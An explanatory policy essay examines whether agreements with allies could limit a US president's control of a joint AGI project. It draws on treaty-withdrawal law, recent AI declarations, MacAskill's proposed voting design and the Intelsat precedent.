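# Could Agreements with Allies Limit a US President's Control of a Joint AGI Project?

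## Joint AGI projects and how the United States enters and leaves agreements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as people. In a joint AGI project, several governments, including the US government, would fund and oversee the building of AGI. As of December 2026, nobody has set one up. Private companies build the leading American models, and governments cooperate mostly on chips, minerals, electricity and access for researchers rather than on the models themselves. Some writers on AI policy would like the United States and its allies to build AGI together, partly to share the cost and partly because of a constitutional worry that a purely American government project would leave one person in control of an extremely powerful technology.

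A US president commands the armed forces and can dismiss most senior officials, so an AGI project inside the executive branch would ultimately answer to the president. Presidents have controlled dangerous technologies before, including nuclear weapons, but they have always needed many people to cooperate in order to govern. Officers, analysts and programmers can refuse an order, resign, or talk to Congress or a newspaper. AGI could do much of their work, so a president whose AGI systems followed orders would need far fewer people to cooperate. The officials meant to oversee the project would also mostly be presidential appointees.

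Allied governments are outside that chain of command, so a president cannot dismiss a British minister or a Japanese regulator. If the project's rules gave those governments votes on how anyone may use the system, or physical custody of part of it, the president would need their consent. The research group Forethought has proposed a joint project partly for this reason. The allies' votes would come from an agreement, so how much they limit a president would depend largely on what kind of agreement it is and how easily a president can leave it.

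### Four forms of commitment

The United States can make commitments to other governments in four ways. These differ a lot in who must approve the commitment at home but, in recent practice, much less in who can end it.

| Form | How the United States makes it | Who can end it, on the common view | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president negotiates, two-thirds of the senators present consent, the president ratifies | The president, if the treaty allows exit and Congress has not forbidden it | UN climate convention (1992) |
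| Congressional-executive agreement | Congress authorises or approves it by an ordinary act | Probably the president, though the case for needing Congress is stronger | North American Free Trade Agreement (approved 1993) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president acts on presidential authority alone | The president | Paris climate agreement (2015) |
| Political commitment | Officials sign or endorse a text that creates no legal obligation | Any signatory, at any time, by ceasing to act on it | Pax Silica Declaration (2025) |

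The United States joined the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement by different routes. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount that the Senate consented unanimously to the convention in 1992. The Paris Agreement, which they class as a sole executive agreement, never went to the Senate. President Obama joined it, President Trump left, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. In January 2026 Trump announced, without consulting the Senate, that the United States would also leave the convention, along with more than 60 other agreements and organisations. Nevitt and Patel expect the exit to stand. Although the unanimous vote made the convention look much more solid than the Paris Agreement, it gave the convention no more protection against a president's decision to leave.

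Some argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change still holds, so a future president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. Membership would take effect 90 days after the president deposited the papers, and the United States could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. An ally deciding whether to put money or scientists into an American-led project would have to plan for the United States both leaving and rejoining.

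The view in the table appears to be the prevailing one among scholars on Article II treaties in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, claims more power for the president than this view does, and a smaller group of scholars and members of Congress claims less. Congress has also forbidden the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty unilaterally, and lawyers disagree about whether the ban is constitutional.

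A congressional-executive agreement needs simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature, which is usually easier to get than two-thirds of the Senate. Trade agreements generally take this route. Nevitt and Patel report that during Trump's first term OLC again concluded that the president could act alone, this time to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement. The argument that the president cannot act alone is stronger for these agreements than for Article II treaties, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and Congress approved the agreement by statute. Ending the agreement does not repeal that statute unless the statute provides for it. A joint AGI project would need a great deal of public money, which only Congress can appropriate, so it would probably depend on some act of Congress whatever form the agreement took.

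Political commitments are the easiest agreements to make. No legislature has to approve them, and a government that ignores one risks only its reputation. They can therefore be made quickly, which is presumably why governments have used them so much for AI.

### Leaving under international law and under US law

Two separate bodies of law apply when the United States leaves an agreement, and people often run them together.

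Under international law, the issue is whether the state left by the agreed procedure. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other parties may suspend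 or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement.

None of these three articles depends on whether a country's legislature approved. The Congressional Research Service explains that a head of state generally has authority under international law to withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits it and the state follows the procedure. For the North Atlantic Treaty, that means giving notice and waiting a year.

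The question in US law is which branch of government may decide to leave an agreement. The Constitution explains how to make treaties but not how to end them. Most scholars accept that the president notifies foreign governments that the United States is leaving, but they disagree about who in the US must agree first. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually shared the decision. Over the twentieth century, presidents came to make it alone.

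The same withdrawal can therefore be proper under one body of law and improper under the other. A recent example is the US withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress required the president to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. In 2020 Trump gave the other parties notice without meeting this requirement, which OLC argued was unconstitutional. The other members had received the six months' notice the treaty required, so as far as they were concerned, the United States had left properly and any dispute was between the president and Congress.

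The allies and Congress would therefore have different protections against a president withdrawing from a joint AGI project. The allies could negotiate a long notice period or a treaty with no exit clause, and either would bind the United States internationally. Neither would settle whether US law requires the president to get anyone's permission before withdrawing. Congress could require permission by statute, but the statute would not normally give the allies grounds to reject a notice that met the treaty's terms.

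### Withdrawal, breach and what an American court could apply

A state that withdraws from an agreement ends its membership, usually by giving notice under the agreement's terms. It keeps all its obligations until the notice period ends. A state breaches an agreement by violating it while still a party.

Suppose the members of a joint project agree that no government may use the system for military planning without the others' consent. A president who gives a year's notice, follows the rule for that year and then starts the planning has withdrawn from the agreement, and the allies have had a year to negotiate or to remove their staff and equipment. A president who orders the planning to start without giving notice has breached the agreement, which leaves the allies with Article 60 and the right to stop performing their own obligations. How much that right helps them depends on how much Washington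 needs their contributions. It could help a lot if they supply machines or chips that the project cannot replace, but it may help very little if the model is already trained and stored in a US data centre.

Whether anyone could enforce the rule inside the United States depends partly on whether the treaty is self-executing, meaning that US courts can apply it without a further act of Congress. Many treaties are not. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned an International Court of Justice judgment that required the United States to review the convictions of Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. No one disputed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but the Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to follow it because the treaties behind it were not self-executing on this point. The Court also held that President George W.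 Bush could not change this with a memorandum, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the Mexican nationals, a few months later.

In that case, the president wanted to comply, but the courts would not make a state do so. A president who did not want to comply could use the same doctrine as a defence. If allies wanted American courts to be able to apply the project's rules, they would need treaty wording clearly addressed to courts or, more safely, a statute repeating the rules. A sole executive agreement would give them a weaker legal basis, and a political commitment would give them no legal basis at all.

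Congress could override the treaty's limits in US law by passing a later statute. Self-executing treaties and federal statutes rank equally, and when they conflict, courts apply the newer one under the "last in time" rule. If Congress passed an act allowing uses of the system that the treaty forbade, American officials and courts would follow the act. The United States would still be bound by the treaty under international law and would be in breach of it. Congress went further in 1798, when hostilities with France were possible, and declared by statute that four treaties with that country no longer bound the United States.

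The rule is not much help to a president acting alone, however, because it requires a statute passed by Congress, and an executive order is not enough. Congress can also use the rule against a president. Nevitt and Patel point out that Congress could cancel the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention and so block a president who wanted to rejoin.

### What the United States has signed on AI

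By December 2026, the United States had signed no AI agreement with its partners that came close to what a joint AGI project would need. The largest effort is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Officials from seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the countries as Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union is one of them (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

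The full text of the short declaration is in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The declaration mentions "frontier foundation models", meaning the most advanced general AI models, once, in a list of areas for partnership that also includes logistics and minerals refining. The closest it comes to a promise is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner or provide for a budget, a governing body, a vote or a right of inspection. It also has no exit clause and doesn't need one, since it sets up nothing that a signatory could leave.

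European governments read the declaration the same way. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* quotes a description of it as "not legally binding" and reports that the Commission would separately seek confirmation of an American commitment to guarantee the EU access to advanced chips without export restrictions. Evidently the Commission did not think the declaration had secured this guarantee.

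In June 2026, around the time of a second Pax Silica summit, a companion text gained 35 signatories. Officials also call it the AI Opportunity Statement. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions "joint R&D", but that research concerns energy, minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors. For AI models themselves, the signatories intend to help private industry invest and innovate, which is nearly the opposite of the government oversight that a joint AGI project would involve.

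The United States and 16 other countries then endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a conference in Japan in October 2026, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). They included Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In the White House's account, ministers pledged to widen researchers' access to "super intelligence" tools, data and computing, to try new ways of funding science, and to support young scientists. The phrase "super intelligence" could mislead, because American officials now use it, or "SI", where most people would write "AI", and the pledge is about getting existing tools into laboratories. Nothing in that account suggests a legal duty or a plan to build a system together.

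Ten Pax Silica members signed the most substantial of these texts, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the seven founding members, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department's claim that the declaration turns shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". The signatories agreed on which kinds of technology and infrastructure need protecting, and proposed five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to security. The declaration creates no obligations equivalent to a treaty's, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, and any specific measures depend on later decisions. It is meant to protect sensitive technology from hostile outsiders who might steal or buy it, and the published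 accounts give no sign that it deals with restraining a member's own leader.

Funding for Pax Silica has been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a review of public records by the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is sympathetic to the initiative and calls it the best-placed grouping of its kind, but found few tangible results by August.

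All four texts are political commitments. A president could abandon any of them tomorrow without giving notice, and so could every other signatory.

The US government has nonetheless considered treating one of them, the Pax Silica Declaration, as a firmer commitment. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report from August, describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, signing the declaration is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and countries cannot combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft did not mention China, but President Xi Jinping had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July, and a US official told Reuters that partners "can't have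 it both ways". Countries that joined both would lose their place in the American coalition. Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send the letter or whether they might change it first.

Under the draft, partners would be expected to follow this exclusivity rule even though it is not in the declaration they signed. The only penalty is exclusion, which the United States would impose. At the time of the report, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. It was among the 17 countries that endorsed the Kyoto Vision in October.

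## The case that sharing control with allies would restrain a president

No text the United States has signed on AI gives an ally a vote on what Washington builds or how it uses the result. People have proposed joint projects for several years, but the early proposals addressed a different danger. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) feared AI that escapes human control. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, they proposed making a single secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while member states banned large training runs everywhere else. They hoped the United States and China might champion the plan together. *Taking control* (2023), from the same month, claims the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of highly dangerous systems. But Hausenloy and colleagues had set political feasibility aside and had not worked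 out who would vote on what, which matters a great deal if the worry is one leader taking control.

The philosopher William MacAskill worked out a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks a joint project would help mostly by making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and by having a monopoly on building AGI, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. He expects to be wrong about many of the details, and made them specific so that people could criticise them.

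### Why a coalition might be harder to capture

A country that controlled AGI alone might come to dominate all the others, and MacAskill expects each partner in a joint project to see this and demand checks. Allied leaders wouldn't need to be especially virtuous or care about the American constitution to do so. A German chancellor would want a say in how the project uses AGI in order to protect Germany. A rule that no one may deploy a model without the allies' agreement would also make it harder for a president to use one against Americans. However, an ally might settle for a promise that covers only its own territory, which would not protect Americans.

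MacAskill also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. A national project depends heavily on the character of whoever holds office when AGI arrives. In a coalition that decides by majority, most of the leaders would have to want authoritarian rule or at least go along with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each democratic leader has a 10% chance of being a would-be autocrat, and that these chances are independent. The risk for a single country is then 10%, while the chance that at least five of nine leaders are would-be autocrats is about 0.09%.

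The real gap would be smaller because political movements spread between democracies, so the chances are not independent, and because an ally that needs American troops or trade can give in to an autocrat even if its own leader is not one. The calculation also gives each leader an equal vote, but in MacAskill's design the United States casts more than half the votes on most questions, so the median vote on those questions is always American. His point about the typical leader applies only to decisions made by counting countries rather than voting shares.

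Some Americans might want the checks too. MacAskill lists them among the benefits to the United States, along with shared costs, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. A party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to want limits on the next president. Some of the best American researchers might also be more willing to work on a joint project than a national one. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill adds that this could help most if the president at the time were unpopular with them.

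The case for sharing control is strongest when the alternative is a purely American government project. It is weaker when the alternative is private development under regulation, which could spread control of AGI among several developers from the start. In that comparison, MacAskill counts the concentration of power as a drawback of the joint project, because the plan would create a monopoly that the United States largely controls. He also writes in his footnotes that he increasingly doubts whether a joint project is desirable at all. He now puts more weight on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research less dramatically than he had thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. Forethought has no current plans to continue the work.

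### Members, shares and major decisions

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential suppliers to the chip industry, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances of China joining later. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. He wants the allies to form a bloc before negotiating with Washington, because they could ask for more together.

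Members would receive equity for investing in the project, and countries' votes would depend on how much equity they held. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that don't attack project members or train very large models without the project's permission. The project would divide half of this equally among those countries and half by population. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people. He defends it on the assumption that the plan cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

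A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. The idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let Washington run the project day to day. MacAskill's draft treaty, a plain-English appendix to the proposal, lists these as major decisions:

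- which company to hire to develop the AI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass the project's intellectual property to a company
- whether to refuse a would-be member that is ready to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
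- enforcement of the project's agreements

The limits on the model spec would affect a president most directly. MacAskill writes that they should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. If that worked, a president could not replace reluctant officers and officials with AI systems loyal to the White House. In the draft, however, the loyalty rule is an example of what members might decide, not a term of the treaty, so whether it holds depends on how members vote.

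The draft also offers countries in good standing a commitment that members will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or "to persecute people on its own soil". Read literally, this seems to cover a president who uses the system against Americans. The list of major decisions omits budgets and what a government does with a model once the project has deployed it. The United States could decide these matters by itself, unless the model spec ruled a use out.

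### Working through the votes

A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. Whether the United States could reach that alone depends on who buys the 23%, because equity owned by companies carries no votes. If no country buys any of it, the American 52 points would be 67.5% of the 77 points that carry votes, enough to pass a major decision without allied support.

| Points of the 23 that countries buy | Points that carry votes | US share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
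|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| 1 | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| 11.5 | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| 23 | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States would fall below two-thirds as soon as countries bought slightly more than one point. At first this would hardly help the allies, since almost any one of them could supply the small share of votes Washington lacked. If countries bought all 23 points, the United States and the other founders would together hold 67%, which is barely enough. But Washington could get its extra votes from the buyers instead, so a few rich governments on good terms with the president could help Washington pass a decision that all eight allied founders opposed.

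These figures hold only if the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, which MacAskill does not make clear. If it carries none, the United States starts with 52 points out of 67, or 77.6%. It would keep at least two-thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

The allies' veto therefore depends on a separate rule in the table that sets out the design, which requires at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. A president would have to win over five of the eight allies, and any four allies could stop a decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so even if every Five Eyes country sided with Washington. New Zealand's agreement would count for as much as Japan's, which gives a president a reason to pressure whichever five allies are easiest to persuade.

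Even with this test, the allies could only block major decisions, such as deploying a model. They could not make the project act without American agreement, because every major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the United States always holds more than half. Enforcement is also a major decision, so if a president broke the project's rules, the American representative could block any penalty.

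### What the draft treaty leaves out

The draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but not the requirement that six founders agree. This is probably an oversight, since the requirement appears in both MacAskill's summary and his design table. But under the draft, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, as long as other countries had bought no more than one point of the equity on sale. A president could use the American vote to change the voting rules, drop the limits on the AI's loyalty or redefine good standing, without leaving or breaking the treaty.

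A real treaty based on the sketch would need to include the founders' test and make it at least as hard to amend as the decisions it protects. It would also need the split model weights and shut-off switches that the main proposal includes in case the United States seizes the data centres, because the sketch omits those too.

The draft has no withdrawal clause either, though most international agreements do (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Under the default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, the United States would therefore have to show an implied right to leave. On paper, this would bind the United States more tightly than a clause that let members leave after a year's notice.

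Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a member could leave before permanent terms are due, and the draft provides no tribunal to decide. The draft describes the arrangement as interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner, and the allies could argue that members meant to stay until then. American lawyers could reply that countries buy into the project much as investors buy into a company, and that the organisation on which MacAskill modelled it let members leave on three months' notice.

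The draft also does not require a departing member to delete its copies of the models, pay the other members or give up the computers it hosts. The project would own the models, but half of its computers would be in the United States. If a president announced that the United States was leaving, the government would still have those computers, and the allies could make a legal case against it.

### Intelsat, the model for the proposal

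Much of this design comes from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its early history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built a network alone. The telephone company AT&T already planned one, but that network would mostly have served rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would carry American influence to the developing world. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states agreed on interim terms for Intelsat.

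Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%, while the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives 61.0%. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion to make room. By Forethought's figures, the American share could therefore never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed the United States a veto.

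For fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the United States needed the support of members with a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could then delay a launch or a contract for two months, but they could not block it if all three of the other countries supported the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

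The 1964 rule set the threshold at the largest member's votes plus a margin, so the United States always needed another member's support, however large its own share. The fixed two-thirds threshold in MacAskill's draft doesn't guarantee this. Copying the 1964 rule more closely would ensure that at least one other government had to agree to every major decision, though not necessarily a founding ally.

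The initial terms were generous to the United States because they were temporary. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans insisted on a later renegotiation, which went in their favor. Under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. If the board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). The United States could therefore no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted. Votes still depended on how much each member used the system, and by about 1984 the American share had fallen to 24%, according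 to *The New Cable-TV Act*.

MacAskill borrows the idea of interim terms followed by permanent ones, but for AGI the delay could weaken the allies' position. In the 1960s, they could expect to have more bargaining power at the second negotiation. Permanent terms for AGI might not come until several years after the first system is running, and by then whoever controls it may need partners much less. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to give up influence later if it expected its lead to grow.

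### How Washington loosened its commitment from inside

Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice under both the interim and permanent terms, as the government in Taiwan did in 1976. The United States stayed a member but got out of the part of the agreement it no longer liked.

At first the United States had been the strictest defender of a single global system. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, recounts that during the talks on permanent terms, the United States asked members to promise not to set up or use any rival system for international public traffic, and wanted Intelsat's board to have binding authority over separate systems. France and others wanted room for regional networks, and the two sides compromised in Article XIV(d) of the agreement. A member that planned a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid technical interference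 and "significant economic harm". Intelsat's assembly would then give its findings as non-binding recommendations. A separate paragraph exempted satellites meant solely for national security. By the mid-1980s, European, Arab and South-East Asian members had all completed this consultation for regional systems.

In 1983 American companies began asking the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to compete with Intelsat on international routes. The administration put the applications on hold while it settled its position. On 28 November 1984, in a memorandum of a few sentences, *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, Reagan (1984) determined that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". He cited the 1962 act that created COMSAT, in which Congress had left open the possibility of additional systems. The memorandum also committed the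 United States to consulting Intelsat, as the treaty required.

The FCC conditionally approved the new systems in July 1985. In its order (republished by JAXA, Japan's space agency), the commission deferred to the president's judgement and accepted the administration's limits on what the systems could carry. They could sell customised services, such as private company networks, but could not connect to the public telephone network, Intelsat's main business. In August, Congress made it American policy to support Intelsat and also to allow additional systems in the national interest, provided the country had met its obligations under Article XIV(d) (provision reproduced in the U.S. Code, 2004).

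Those obligations were light. Schwartz reports that the United States had already indicated it would not be bound by a negative finding if it believed it had consulted in good faith. The other members could in principle have expelled the United States, but Schwartz thought this unlikely because it would have disrupted communications worldwide and badly damaged Intelsat.

The treaty had some effect on the administration, which protected Intelsat's core traffic and followed the consultation procedure. But the president still reversed the policy on which the United States had founded the organisation, while the country remained a member and, in its government's view, kept to the rules. In the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win goodwill, and Intelsat became a private company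 in 2001.

### From satellites to AGI

Intelsat supports one part of MacAskill's case fairly well. The United States had a commanding lead in satellites but chose to give its allies votes on major decisions, partly because it needed things from them such as radio frequencies and ground stations. It took only two years to get from the founding statute to the signed agreement. Forethought points out that the United States relies on other countries more heavily for AGI than it did for satellites, because nobody can yet replace the chip-making machines of ASML in the Netherlands or the factories of TSMC in Taiwan. Allies may therefore be able to bargain for more than they got in 1964.

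Intelsat is much weaker evidence that such votes would restrain a president. Its members mostly argued about contracts, prices and types of satellite, and no president could have used its network to do without the army or the civil service. The armed forces kept their most sensitive communications on their own satellites, outside the treaty. If an AGI treaty had a similar exemption for national security, it would not cover the uses people fear most, and American negotiators would probably ask for one. Forethought acknowledges that military importance makes a joint AGI project harder to arrange, though it thinks a small group of trusted members could still arrange one.

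The commercial stakes are also much larger for AI than for satellites. Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion in 2025 and the AI market at over $600 billion, before anyone has built AGI. The US government loosened its commitment to Intelsat when a handful of companies wanted to sell satellite capacity. A president who thought AGI would decide which country dominated the century would have a far stronger reason to look for a way around the rules.

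Allies would also have more reason to resist. Many of Intelsat's members in 1984 had wanted separate systems before the Americans did, and none had to fear for its independence if Washington got its way. The other founders of an AGI project would care much more about holding the United States to its word. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one member had gained a decisive advantage over the rest.

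## The case that a president can leave any agreement alone

Allied votes, limits on the model and penalties for breaking the rules would bind a president only while the United States belonged to the project. Most American specialists in foreign relations law think a president can usually withdraw without asking Congress. Lawyers in the executive branch also think Congress could not stop a president from withdrawing.

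Presidents may be able to withdraw from an agreement on their own only when Congress is silent, or their power to withdraw may be exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot restrict it. These claims have very different consequences for a joint AGI project, though people often treat them as one. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to pay for the project anyway, and it could add a sentence forbidding the president to withdraw. That sentence would be legally binding only if the president's power is not exclusive.

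Section 313 of the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018) is the best-known statement of the rule for when Congress is silent. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatement, which courts often consult but do not have to follow. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the rule lets a president withdraw the country from a Senate-approved treaty if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has limited it.

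Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago who helped write the Restatement, and Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led OLC in 2003 and 2004, both accept this power, but neither accepts that it is exclusive. OLC and John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who worked at OLC under George W. Bush, say it is exclusive.

### Where the power comes from

The Constitution does not mention ending treaties, so arguments about who can end them have to start from the powers it does mention. The most modest argument relies on the treaty's exit clause. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) argues that when the Senate consents to a treaty with an exit clause, it consents to the president using that clause, just as it consents to the president carrying out the rest. The president has a constitutional duty to execute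 the laws faithfully, and treaties are among them. Senators know that presidents use exit clauses alone, and they keep approving treaties that contain them. This argument is fairly convincing, but it rests on an inference about what the Senate meant, so it would fail if the Senate wrote the opposite into its resolution of consent.

OLC's other main argument is that the president alone speaks for the United States abroad. Only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty, and the president can decline to ratify even after two-thirds of the Senate has consented. Leaving a treaty requires a formal notice to foreign governments, which Congress has no means of sending. Few people dispute any of this, but the sole right to deliver a message doesn't necessarily include the sole right to decide what is in it. OLC answers that leaving is itself an act of diplomacy, so whoever conducts diplomacy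 must decide whether and when to do it.

Yoo (2026), in *Yes, President Trump Can Withdraw from NATO*, argues from the opening words of the Constitution's first two articles. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", while Article II gives the president "the executive Power" with no such qualification. Yoo concludes that the president holds every power that eighteenth-century lawyers considered executive, except where the text takes something away. Control over treaties was one of these powers, since in Britain the king made them. The text gives the Senate a part in making treaties but not in ending them, so Yoo thinks the president keeps the power to end them.

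Alexander Hamilton made much the same argument in 1793, when George Washington declared the country neutral in France's war with Britain despite a treaty of alliance with France. Hamilton wrote that the president needs the Senate's consent to make a treaty but can suspend one alone. James Madison replied that a president has no more right to suspend a treaty than to suspend any other law. Yoo treats Hamilton as having won the debate. OLC also concludes that the president can act alone, but it concedes that the founders left no clear answer.

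Yoo adds that it would make little sense for a president to be able to block a treaty but not to end one later. But the same reasoning would let just over a third of the senators present end a treaty, since they can also block one, and nobody thinks they have that power.

### The comparison with dismissing officials

The Constitution's clause on appointing officials comes immediately after its clause on treaties. The Senate must consent before a president appoints a cabinet secretary or an ambassador, but the president can dismiss either without its consent. The Constitution mentions neither dismissing officials nor leaving treaties. The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that the power to remove executive officials belongs to the president, and both OLC and Yoo say the same reasoning covers treaties.

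A president can dismiss the officials who carry out presidential orders because a president has to be able to direct them. A treaty is different because it is a promise to another country, and it can also be part of the law that those officials must obey.

Yoo expected the comparison to get stronger in June 2026, when the Supreme Court was due to decide whether President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom Congress had protected from removal without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices sided with Trump and overturned a 1935 precedent. The ruling gives Yoo some support because the majority reasoned from the same grant of executive power (DLA Piper, 2026). But it does not settle whether Congress can forbid a withdrawal, because it concerned the president's subordinates rather than treaties, and on the same day the Court made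 an exception for the Federal Reserve because of a long tradition of independence (Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned*, 2026).

### Practice since 1899

When the text is unclear, American courts give weight to how presidents and Congress have long acted. Lawyers call this "historical gloss", and Bradley bases the president's power mainly on it.

Presidents began to move away from shared decisions in 1899, when William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without approval from Congress or the Senate. The executive branch was still unsure of its authority in 1909, when it called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method in a memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Calvin Coolidge acted alone in ending an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico in 1927, and the practice became common under Franklin Roosevelt.

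In The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, Bradley writes that presidents have ended dozens of treaties alone since Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, a step the Supreme Court declined to review. Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, counts five Senate-approved treaties that Trump left in his first term and at least one, a tax treaty with Hungary, that Joe Biden left. Bradley thinks presidents began acting alone partly because America's role in the world grew and partly because more treaties had exit clauses. Government lawyers also helped by approving each step.

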